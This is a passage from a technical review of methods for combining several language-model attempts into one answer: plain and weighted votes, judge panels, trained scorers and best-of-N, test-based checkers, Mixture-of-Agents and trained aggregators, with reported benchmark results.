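The three methods rank in the same order under both sets of judges, so the method of choosing mattered for this team, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The judge-picked answers led the baseline by 0.31 with the original panel and by 0.11 with independent judges, so roughly two thirds of the lead came from judges scoring their own choices. On the original panel, Sonnet gave these answers a win rate of 0.958, while DeepSeek, the only judge from a different company than all the writers, gave them 0.595.

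The independent scoring has problems too. Maryanskyy used three judges but dropped GPT-4o-mini from the main figures because it declared a tie in 99.6% of its comparisons. The other two declared ties in 77% and 50% of theirs.

For the three copies of Opus, the independent judges declared a tie in all 756 comparisons, and Maryanskyy concludes that copies of one model write functionally identical answers. That is hard to believe of poems and courtroom scenes written at a temperature of 0.7. The baseline was also the best answer from an Opus-only run, so the judges may have been comparing some answers with themselves. This condition is therefore weak evidence that choosing among repeated runs of one model has no benefit.

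The vote was unusual because the writers judged one another's work and their own. If each preferred its own answer, the vote would end in a three-way tie and a random pick, which would explain a win rate of almost exactly 0.5. This result is weak evidence about plurality votes on questions with short answers.

The team that included the small model Claude Haiku did best. Maryanskyy suggests that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise. But Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding Haiku from that of removing GPT-5.4. Maryanskyy had also not planned this comparison in advance. He estimated the threshold at about 0.57 from a pilot with eight tasks, but did not measure selector quality directly. The experiment therefore supports the idea that variety needs a good selector, but doesn't show how good the selector must be.

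### Weighting the votes

A plain vote counts a weak model as much as a strong one. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, work out the best weights for questions with K options. If a model is right with probability x and its wrong answers are spread evenly, it gives any particular wrong option with probability (1 − x)/(K − 1). Its vote for an option is therefore (K − 1)x/(1 − x) times as likely if that option is right as if another one is. When the models err independently, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up like votes:

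weight = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

In a weighted vote on a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. With one 90% model and two 60% models, the weighted vote always follows the strong model and is right 90% of the time, while a plain majority vote is right less often. Six of the weaker models would have to agree to outvote the strong one. A model that only guesses gets a weight of zero.

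Computing these weights requires each model's accuracy, which normally takes an answer key to measure. Ai and colleagues instead estimate it from how often the models agree. In their example, four models answer yes-or-no questions; two are always right and two guess at random. The vote is tied when both guessers are wrong, so majority voting with random tie-breaking is right on 7/8 of questions. But over many questions, the first two models always agree with each other, while each guesser agrees with any other model only half the time. A method that uses these agreement rates can identify the reliable pair and get every question right.

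Agreement reveals accuracy only if the models don't share errors. Two models with the same misconceptions would also agree with each other all the time, and this method would trust them. In practice the gains were small but consistent. These are the results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4:

| Questions | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which of two replies is better) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
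| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a maternal health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

A plain vote among four voters with two options often ties, so some of the gain on the first and third sets probably comes from breaking ties better. One of the two ways of estimating the weights beat the plain vote in 47 of 48 combinations of models and benchmarks. The weighted vote beat the best single model twice and lost to it once, though identifying that model in advance would require labeled answers.

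Weighting the votes helps much less when several models make the same error. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the plain vote was right 17.2% of the time and the weighted vote 24.8%. As *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out, changing the weights can only change which submitted answer wins.

Attempts from one model have the same average accuracy, so weighting their votes by accuracy makes no difference, but weighting them by the model's confidence in each attempt might. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test with GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks, with 16 attempts per question. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence beat a plain vote, and stating confidence as a score from 0 to 10 worked better than using three verbal levels.

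Stated confidence would rarely be enough for a single right answer to win, though. In the pool of five about divisible numbers, three attempts answered 60 and one gave the right answer, 50. If the attempt with 50 reported a confidence of 10, it would win only if the confidences of the three that answered 60 added up to less than 10. A model that misreads a question the same way three times is not especially likely to report low confidence each time.

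The benefit of weighting votes by confidence also depends on how the model was trained. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a model trained only to answer correctly with one whose training also rewarded informative confidence estimates. The two were almost equally accurate on a single attempt, but the second gained consistently more from confidence-weighted votes.

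### Asking a model to pick

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced universal self-consistency, which extends voting to essays, summaries and programs, which seldom match exactly. The method puts all the attempts into one prompt and asks a model to select the one most consistent with the rest. With eight attempts by Google's PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote. On free-text answers to TruthfulQA, where an ordinary vote is impossible, 67.7% of its selected answers were truthful, compared with 62.1% for a single temperature-zero answer.

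The method is still a kind of vote, so it will tend to pick a wrong answer when that answer is common. With 16 attempts instead of eight, its accuracy on GSM8K fell, and it picked the most common answer less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with the longer prompt and with counting. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) also finds that the method loses accuracy on questions with short answers. Where answers can match exactly, counting them with ordinary software takes less compute and works at least as well.

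The task affects how carefully the model compares answers. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) gives two examples. In one, the model checked several solutions to a grade-school maths problem step by step before choosing. In the other, it chose one of several programs without comparing them. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but comparing programs by reading them is harder than comparing numbers.

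A prompt can ask a model to choose the best answer rather than the most typical one. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes this approach in the system that won the second AI Mathematical Olympiad progress prize. A reasoning model read summaries of several solutions and selected one, which gave modest gains over a vote. The method became unstable with more than 32 solutions because they no longer fitted into one prompt.

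Training can make a model better at choosing an answer. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick a correct solution from sets of 2 to 16, where at least one but no more than half were correct. In many of these sets, correct solutions are in the minority, which is when a vote is most likely to fail. The trained model consistently beat both a plain vote and the same model without this training on maths and programming problems. A selector like this could close some of the gap between Nitarach's votes and pass@20 in a contest such as AIMO 3.

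### Panels of judges

Maryanskyy cites findings that judge models favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. Shuffling the answers deals with the position bias but not the other two. The usual remedy is to add judges from other companies, which works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items from each of two datasets. On 1,000 items from a third dataset, they judged which of two explanations fits a story. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. Using the same formula for effective votes as for repeated attempts, the nine judges were worth 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 independent votes on the three datasets.

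| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli identified the best judge using the same items used for scoring, which nobody could do in advance. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Picking Sonnet for MNLI would have given 68.3%, less than the panel. So a panel protects against choosing a poor judge, even if it rarely beats the best one.

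Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable disagreements. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, so the "wrong" answer there was often one that many people gave. Such disagreements can't explain all the shared errors, because all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On the 319 MNLI items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would almost always have been right when they all agreed.

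Kohli tried standard ways of combining the judges' verdicts, including weighting each judge by accuracy. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's score and the score nine independent judges would have reached.

Adding judges can even lower the share of accepted attempts that are right. Suppose a pool has 40 right attempts and 60 wrong ones, of which 20 are persuasive. A judge accepts each right attempt 90% of the time, each persuasive wrong one 70% of the time, and the other wrong ones never. One judge will accept about 36 right attempts and 14 wrong ones, so 72% of the accepted attempts are right. A very large panel deciding by majority will accept all 40 right attempts, but also all 20 persuasive wrong ones, because about 70% of the judges accept each of them. The share that are right then drops to 67%.

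Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves in general that adding judges lowers the share of accepted attempts that are right if it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. In the example, the factors are 1.43 for wrong acceptances and 1.11 for right ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges.

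A consistency test can catch some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one of these is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. If both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the test can't detect the mistake. Of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts, up to 37% were false, and the test could prove this for at least 11%.

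### Trained scorers and large pools

Best-of-N returns the attempt that a trained scorer rates highest. Unlike a vote, it lets a single attempt win, whether that attempt is outstanding or the scorer has overrated it.

Suppose a scorer ranks attempts well, except that a fault gives one attempt in 1,000 a huge score regardless of its quality. With ten attempts, the fault appears 1% of the time and hardly matters. With 1,000 attempts, it appears 63% of the time, and each time the system in effect returns a random attempt. Selector quality first rises with N and then falls towards zero, although the scorer never changed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as one of four possible patterns. In the others, quality keeps improving, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

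Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the effect exactly. Rank a model's attempts at a question by score, with u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average accuracy of the attempts at rank u. Then:

accuracy of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

The factor N · u^(N−1) is the same for all ranks when N is 1 and is increasingly concentrated near u = 1 as N grows. With 64 attempts, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. A scorer may therefore rank attempts well on average and do well on the usual scorer benchmarks, but still fail with large pools because it gives its very highest scores to bad answers.

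Whether best-of-N keeps improving as N grows depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve regardless of an attempt's quality, very large errors are so rare that accuracy keeps rising. If very large errors are more common, a high enough score is more likely to come from an error than from a good answer, and accuracy eventually falls back to that of a random attempt.

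Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in public data from 2024, with 13 trained scorers, five benchmarks and 32 attempts per question. The top-scored answers were worse than a random pick in six of the 65 combinations of scorer and benchmark, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. With the scorer Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was best at two attempts and 5.9 points lower at 32. With three other scorers, accuracy fell as soon as there was more than one attempt to choose from, by 7.6 to 17.1 points in total. They found no such failures up to 32 attempts on maths, science, general knowledge or following instructions.

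Over-optimisation was uncommon in pools of this size, but it is a particular risk for deliberately varied pools. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) is based on the view that scorers go wrong on answers unlike their training data. Unusual prompts, high temperatures and unfamiliar models all produce more of those answers. One remedy is to favour answers that resemble the scorer's training data, but this can also reject unusual answers that are better, which are the reason for seeking variety. The paper's method scores unfamiliar answers more cautiously, and its results kept improving as N grew.

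A scorer can also learn from the pool as a whole. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained one on answers from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its inputs included how similar each answer was to the others, how confident the model was, and how accurate that model had been on the same benchmark. Averaged over four benchmarks, the scorer beat the best of the three models by 4.6 points and a majority vote by 8.1. Similarity to the other answers was the most useful input, so the scorer is partly a refined form of voting.

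The test had only 200 questions per benchmark. Kallem also reports drawing 1,000 different questions from TruthfulQA, which has 817, so some of the test questions may have appeared in training.

A better pool may barely improve the answers a scorer chooses. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) kept a trained verifier fixed and replaced the model that wrote the attempts with a larger one. Pass@16 rose by 2.8 points, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. On the hardest set of problems, the verifier closed about an eighth of the gap between a plain vote and a perfect selector.

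### Tests and proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so any accepted proof of the right statement will do, and s is almost exactly 1. With a thorough set of tests for a program, s is close to 1.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed the difference such checks make by drawing up to 10,000 attempts per problem. With the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 maths problems, pass@N rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Voting and a trained scorer gained little from the extra right answers, and the one that improved more went only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. A single attempt was right 27% of the time, so s fell from about 0.24 to 0.20 even though the pool got better. Some right answers among 10,000 attempts are bound to be lucky guesses, but they can explain only part of the gap.

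On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, when tests were used to select the successful fixes. Five attempts with this model solved more bugs than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% versus 26.7%), at about a fifth of the price. These are pass@N figures, the share of bugs that at least one of N attempts fixes, because the same tests were used to select and score the fixes. A programmer with a new bug may not yet have a test that detects it.

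Tests are often incomplete, and Iyengar's formula shows how much that costs. For one question, let R be the chance that an attempt is right and the checker accepts it, and let A be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt at all. If the system returns a random accepted attempt:

chance of a right answer = (R / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the limit is R/A, the share of accepted attempts that are right. Suppose that 10% of attempts are right and the checker accepts 90% of those:

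| Share of wrong attempts the checker accepts | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 85% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 80% | 91% |
| 10% | 9% | 49% | 50% |
| Perfect selector (pass@N) | 10% | 88% | 100% |

A checker that accepts one in ten wrong attempts limits the system to about 50% accuracy here. The limit is lower on harder questions because fewer attempts are right. If only 1% of attempts are right, a checker that accepts 1% of the wrong ones reaches at most 48% instead of 91%. Iyengar also confirmed an earlier finding that a larger share of wrong programs pass tests when a stronger model writes the programs.

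*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists code with tests, formal proofs and numerical answers with a key as cases that have a reliable checker, and notes that most everyday uses have nothing comparable. According to *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), a checker for finished answers doesn't necessarily help to choose between half-finished ones, so an agent may still have to guess its next step.

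For some tasks, a model can learn to check answers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that a trained verifier had a selection error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote, on questions where the pool had both right and wrong attempts. However, the task was the Countdown number puzzle, whose answers are easy to check.

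### The popularity trap in programming

When testing is slow, a developer may be able to run only a few of the programs in a pool. Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2026), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, studied which ones to pick. Ten open models each wrote ten programs per problem, and different rules chose ten of the resulting hundred for testing. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed. Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval-Java and Defects4J, consist of bugs to repair, and LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems:

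| Programs tested | HumanEval-Java (164) | Defects4J (525) | LiveCodeBench (454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from the best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| The ten most like the rest of the pool | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| The first from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Ten chosen to differ from one another | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| All hundred (a perfect selector) | 141 | 205 | 185 |

Picking the most typical programs worked much worse than picking programs that differed from each other. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues call this the popularity trap. Models often write similar programs with the same fault, so the most typical programs can all be wrong. On Defects4J, choosing ten programs for their differences solved 164 problems, while choosing the ten most typical solved 25.

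Part of the trap probably comes from how the models produced the programs. They listed their ten most probable programs instead of sampling at random, and these tend to be near-copies of one another. Testing the ten most typical programs in the pool may therefore amount to testing one program ten times. The similarity measure also compared the code's text and structure, not what the code did. Agreement about what the code did was useful when Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write database queries and grouped them by their results. The most common result was right 45.6% of the time, compared with 41.9% for a random pick.

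The rule that favours differences also selects only which attempts to test, and the test results determine the answer. Without tests, a user would still have to choose among ten very different programs. On LiveCodeBench, taking the first program from each model worked better than maximising differences, by 169 problems to 160, so a mix of models was already varied enough.

### How much variety to buy

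When a reliable check can identify correct answers, a second model is worth adding if it solves problems the first keeps failing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at the maths problems in Brown and colleagues' set succeed 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates that ten attempts solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding the older Gemma-7B helps only to a limited extent, because the two models tend to struggle with the same problems (their success rates on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80).

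Choosing the answer by vote can reverse the same decision. In the invented test, mixing two prompts raised pass@8 but lowered the vote's score.

Iyengar's SPLIT method uses a small set of questions with marked answers to decide how to divide a budget among models, attempts and checks. It estimates how often each model succeeds, how much their failures overlap and how often the checker is wrong, then predicts the result of every possible division. On new questions, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight. Iyengar also tested fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model or always adding judges, and each lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The method needs the marked questions to resemble the later ones, and it chooses only among the models and checkers the developer already has.

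## Writing a new answer from several attempts

Sometimes a pool of attempts contains the parts of the right answer but not the answer. Suppose two attempts work out the cost of fencing a field. One finds the correct perimeter, 60 metres, but misreads the price as £8 a metre and answers £480. The other reads the price correctly as £6 but adds the sides up to 50 metres and answers £300. The right answer is £360, which a vote or judge can't choose because neither attempt gives it. A model that reads both attempts and checks each step could take the perimeter from one and the price from the other. If it checked carelessly, it could instead combine the two mistakes and answer £400.

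### Mixture-of-Agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known method of synthesis in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. Several models, the proposers, each answer the question. Another model, the aggregator, then reads the question and all the answers and writes a new answer. Its prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong and an instruction not to simply copy them. The process can have more layers. In the three-layer version, six models answer, the same six each write a new answer after reading the whole first set, and one aggregator reads the second set and writes the final answer, for a total of 13 answers.

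The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests. A GPT-4 judge compares each reply with one by GPT-4. The score is how often the judge prefers the new reply, adjusted so that longer replies gain no advantage. Six open models in three layers scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, the best single model at the time, and 43.9% for the aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B, on its own.

With two layers, Wang and colleagues also compared answers from different models with repeated answers from one model:

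| Answers the aggregator reads | From different models | From one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.3% | 56.7% |

They concluded that different models make better proposers than one model repeated. But the result depends on which model they repeated, and another of their experiments, which used each of the six models in turn as the only proposer, suggests they chose a poor one. Qwen1.5-110B scored exactly 56.7% in that experiment, the same as the single model in the table, so it was almost certainly that model. WizardLM-2-8x22B scored 63.8%, higher than all six models together.

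In another comparison, synthesis did much better than having Qwen1.5-110B pick one of the six answers. The selector had to reply with only the name of the best model, so it could not compare the answers in writing. This may be why synthesis did better here but clearly worse than a panel of judges in Maryanskyy's experiment.

In one example, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth" by Rob Thomas. One model described its mix of rock, pop and Latin music, another mentioned that Thomas recorded it with the guitarist Santana, and WizardLM-2 mentioned its 12 weeks at the top of the American chart. The aggregator's merged reply included all three points. The judge gave it a preference score of 0.99, the same score as WizardLM-2's reply. In a second example, none of the six replies scored well, and the merged reply scored only 0.33.

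### Six answers from the best model

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the different models were necessary. They kept the benchmark and the aggregator but gave all six proposer places to WizardLM-2, the strongest of the six models. This version, which they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the six different models in the same two layers. It also slightly beat the three-layer mixture, which scored 65.1% and used 13 answers instead of 7.

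The reason is probably the quality of the models. WizardLM-2 alone scored 53.1%, while the six models averaged 37.3% and the weakest scored 25.4%. The 6.6-point lead may be slightly too large, because Wang and colleagues had measured 61.3% for what appears to be the same mixture.

Self-MoA still used two models in this test: WizardLM-2 wrote the answers and Qwen1.5-110B merged them. Writing and merging seem to be different skills. When Wang and colleagues had WizardLM-2 merge the six models' answers, it scored 52.9%, compared with 61.3% for Qwen1.5-110B. An aggregator may also gain from reading another model's answers instead of its own. Qwen1.5-110B scored 60.6% when merging Llama-3-70B's answers and 56.7% when merging its own, even though Llama-3-70B is the weaker model when answering alone, at 34.4%.

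Li and colleagues then tried three small models with different strengths: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge, Qwen2-Math-7B for maths and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for programming. They tested 13 mixtures of six answers on MMLU, on competition maths (MATH) and on CRUX, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. The mixtures in the table are the best of the 13 on each benchmark:

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
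|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one attempt | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best mixture, merged by Qwen2-7B | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six attempts by the best model, merged by Qwen2-7B | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Attempts by the best model, merged by that model | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On CRUX and MATH, a single attempt by the specialist beat every mixture. Merging also did little to help the maths model, though that model's prompt had room for only three shortened attempts.

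Self-MoA had an advantage here because it used the best model for each benchmark, and a user often doesn't know which model suits a question. Li and colleagues therefore averaged the three benchmarks, as if the questions arrived mixed together. Six answers from DeepSeek-Coder, the best model overall, scored 59.69%. Only two of the 13 mixtures scored higher, at 59.86% and 60.04%, and both combined DeepSeek-Coder with the maths model. Their leads of 0.17 and 0.35 points could easily be chance.

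Mixing models should be most likely to help when they are equally good. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both score about 66% on MMLU. Three answers from each, merged by Qwen2-7B, scored 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six answers from Qwen2-7B and 71.3% for six from Llama. Mixing helped most clearly after the aggregator had already processed 30 answers from Qwen2-7B, a few at a time. Adding answers from Llama then raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which scores 5 points lower on MMLU, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

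### What quality and diversity are worth

To measure the trade-off, Li and colleagues built about 70 pools for each benchmark from different mixtures of the three specialised models at five temperatures. A pool's quality was the average accuracy of its members, and its diversity was the Vendi score of its six answers. They then fitted:

accuracy of the merged answer = α × quality + β × diversity + constant

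They rescaled both measures so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between pools. The last column is the share of the variation in accuracy that the formula explains:

| | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

So diversity does help when quality stays the same, but quality matters more. Judging by the coefficients, a one-standard-deviation increase in a pool's diversity makes up for a drop in quality of about 0.7 standard deviations on MMLU (1.8/2.6), 0.6 on MATH and 0.3 on CRUX.

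These coefficients are specific to the pools tested. A standardised coefficient depends on how much the measure varies, and the three specialists differ greatly in quality on each benchmark. Among models of similar ability, quality would vary less and its coefficient would shrink. The 70 pools also reuse the same three models, so they provide less evidence than 70 independent tests would.

*Balancing Act* (Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the right balance depends on the task. Neither the most consistent answers nor the most diverse models were best on every task, and arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and following instructions each required different abilities. The paper's method, Dynamic Mixture of Agents, uses a score of how consistent the answers are to control the mixture, and it set a record on a group of hard reasoning tasks.

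Weak members cause similar trouble when models write one answer together by averaging their probabilities for each next token. In *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of doing this on six benchmarks, combining the best two or three of five small models for each benchmark. Adding the third model lowered the average score of all four methods, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. Some of the damage comes from matching up the models' vocabularies, since models split words into tokens differently. In one example, a bad match put a stray space in the middle of "epinephrine".

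Zeng and colleagues then gave less weight to tokens and models that differed from the rest, and more to confident models. With this correction, adding the third model no longer hurt and instead raised the average by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The three-model groups averaged 65.5% to 65.8%, only slightly above the 65.3% average of the best single model on each benchmark.

### One answer, the same answer repeated, or several

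Li and colleagues tested only models from 2024, none of which reasons at length before answering. The newest test with a mixed panel, Kim's FRAMES experiment from October 2026, compared a weaker panel with a stronger one, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the aggregator. The stronger panel, made up of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, also had more room to reason.

Kim compared four conditions on the same 200 questions. Luna answered with no candidate answers, with one, with the same one three times, or with three from different models. It saw only the candidates' final answers, without their reasoning or any documents:

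| Panel | No candidates | One candidate | One candidate, three times | Three different candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 46.5% | 45.2% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| Stronger | 46.5% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

The measured effect of diversity depends on whether the baseline is one answer or three copies of it. With the weaker panel, three different answers scored 3.7 points below one answer but 2.7 points above three copies. Switching to the stronger panel raised the score with three different answers by 20.5 points. Diversity accounts for about 10 of those points if the baseline is one answer, but less than one if it is three copies.

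The standards give different results because repetition affects the aggregator, to which three copies of an answer look like three models agreeing. Only 21% of the weaker panel's answers were right, and repeating a wrong one lowered Luna's accuracy by 8.7 points compared with showing it once. In the stronger panel, 55% were right, and repeating a right one raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Three copies are therefore an unfairly low baseline for a weak panel and a high one for a strong panel. Kim calls this breakdown exploratory, and the model that graded the answers sometimes rejected correct ones with unusual wording.

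A single candidate isn't a neutral baseline either, because the aggregator has less to read and only one chance of seeing the right answer. The figures also suggest that Luna treated good and bad candidates differently. With one candidate from the weaker panel it scored 45.2%, close to the 46.5% it scored with no candidates, so it must have ignored many of the wrong ones. With one from the stronger panel it scored 55.3%, about the same as the panel's own 55%.

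On MultiHopRAG, a set of questions that require combining facts from news articles, Kim gave Luna pairs of answers from different models. Luna scored 9.3 points higher with these pairs than with two copies of one answer and 1.0 point higher than with a single answer, but 3.0 points lower than with no candidates. A study that reported only the comparison with copies would therefore recommend a method that did no better than giving Luna no candidates.

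The experiments don't show whether the stronger panel beats its best member. In an earlier test with a slightly different set-up, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone scored 61.5% on FRAMES, almost the same as the panel's 62.0%. Kim also didn't give Luna three separate attempts by Gemini, which would have been the equivalent of Self-MoA.

Merging final answers can also lose information. In another experiment, each candidate answered from a different set of documents, and Luna merged the answers without seeing the documents. It scored 47.2% on FRAMES, compared with 65.6% when it read all the documents and 65.7% when it had both the documents and the candidate answers. On MultiHopRAG, Luna scored 91.0% with the documents alone, 74.7% with the candidate answers alone and 80.7% with both, so adding the candidate answers made it miss some answers it could have found from the documents.

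### Training a model to merge

All the aggregators described so far were ordinary models following a prompt. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained an aggregator, AggLM, with reinforcement learning. They sampled 128 attempts by Qwen3-1.7B at each of about 40,000 maths problems and divided the attempts into sets of eight. A second copy of the model read each set, wrote a new solution, and received a reward if the final answer was right.

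In most sets of attempts, the most common answer is right, so a model can earn its reward by copying it. Training on every set, or only on the hard sets where the majority was wrong, gave little improvement over the untrained model. The best results came from training on all the hard sets and a smaller number of easy ones.

These are the scores on four contests of 30 problems each, two from AIME and two from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), averaged over many sets of eight attempts:

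| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Vote of eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Merging, untrained | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Merging, trained | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Pass@8 | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Training raised merging from about level with voting to 3 to 5 points above it. On the 0-to-1 scale of selector quality, voting scored from 0.18 to 0.67 and AggLM from 0.43 to 0.77. The gain was largest when the most common answer had few votes, which is when a pool is most varied. AggLM also beat voting on attempts by the stronger Qwen3-8B, though only by about a point on the two AIME contests. Training the original model on the same problems without merging barely changed its scores.

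AggLM wrote about 3,000 tokens per answer, while a fresh attempt took more than 10,000. It writes less because it relies on the attempts it reads, which is a weakness when they are bad. Zhao and colleagues also gave it attempts that Qwen3-1.7B had made with its reasoning mode off. On AIME 2024, a single such attempt was right 11.8% of the time, a vote of eight 18.1%, and AggLM 30.0%. But the same model was right 50.9% of the time when it reasoned through the problem alone. The pattern was the same on the other three contests.

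*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system called Sample Set Aggregator. A small trained model reads several attempts and gives the final answer, which worked better than using a trained scorer to choose one attempt. Because the small model needs only the text of the attempts, it can also merge answers from commercial models whose internals are secret.

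Training a model only to answer well may not make it good at merging several attempts. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's merged answers worse than they were before the training. The remedy is to include merging tasks in the training.

### Reasoning models that merge their own attempts

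In self-aggregation, one model writes several attempts, reads them and writes the final answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four sets of competition problems, using two versions of Qwen3-4B and Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large open reasoning model from Moonshot. Without special training, self-aggregation beat both a single attempt and a plurality vote. These models are much newer than those in the Self-MoA tests, and the result fits the earlier finding that one good model can supply a useful pool of attempts by itself.

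It still needs some variety. Aggarwal and colleagues raised the temperature of the initial attempts by the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and kept the merging step the same. These are averages over three contests:

| Temperature | One attempt | At least one right in the pool | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65.8% | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| 0.8 | 65.8% | 81.3% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 | 65.7% | 81.7% | 75.2% |

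The extra randomness barely lowered quality, and the merged score rose by 1.1 points. The regression favours diversity in this case, where variety increases and quality stays fixed. The effect is small and comes from one model, and Aggarwal and colleagues give no margin of error.

The model must also be able to judge what it reads, which seems to require instruction training. Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no such training, got worse with each round of merging its own answers. Its average over four sets of problems fell from 15.5% for a single attempt to 14.3% after one round and 11.5% after three.

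### When every attempt is wrong

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, AggLM correctly answered 510 on an AIME problem about the area of a triangular region, although all eight attempts were wrong. The printed reasoning shows only limited combining of the attempts. AggLM calculated 510 itself, noted that the attempts had answered 15, 28 and 508, considered whether 508 was right, and kept 510 but said it wasn't sure.

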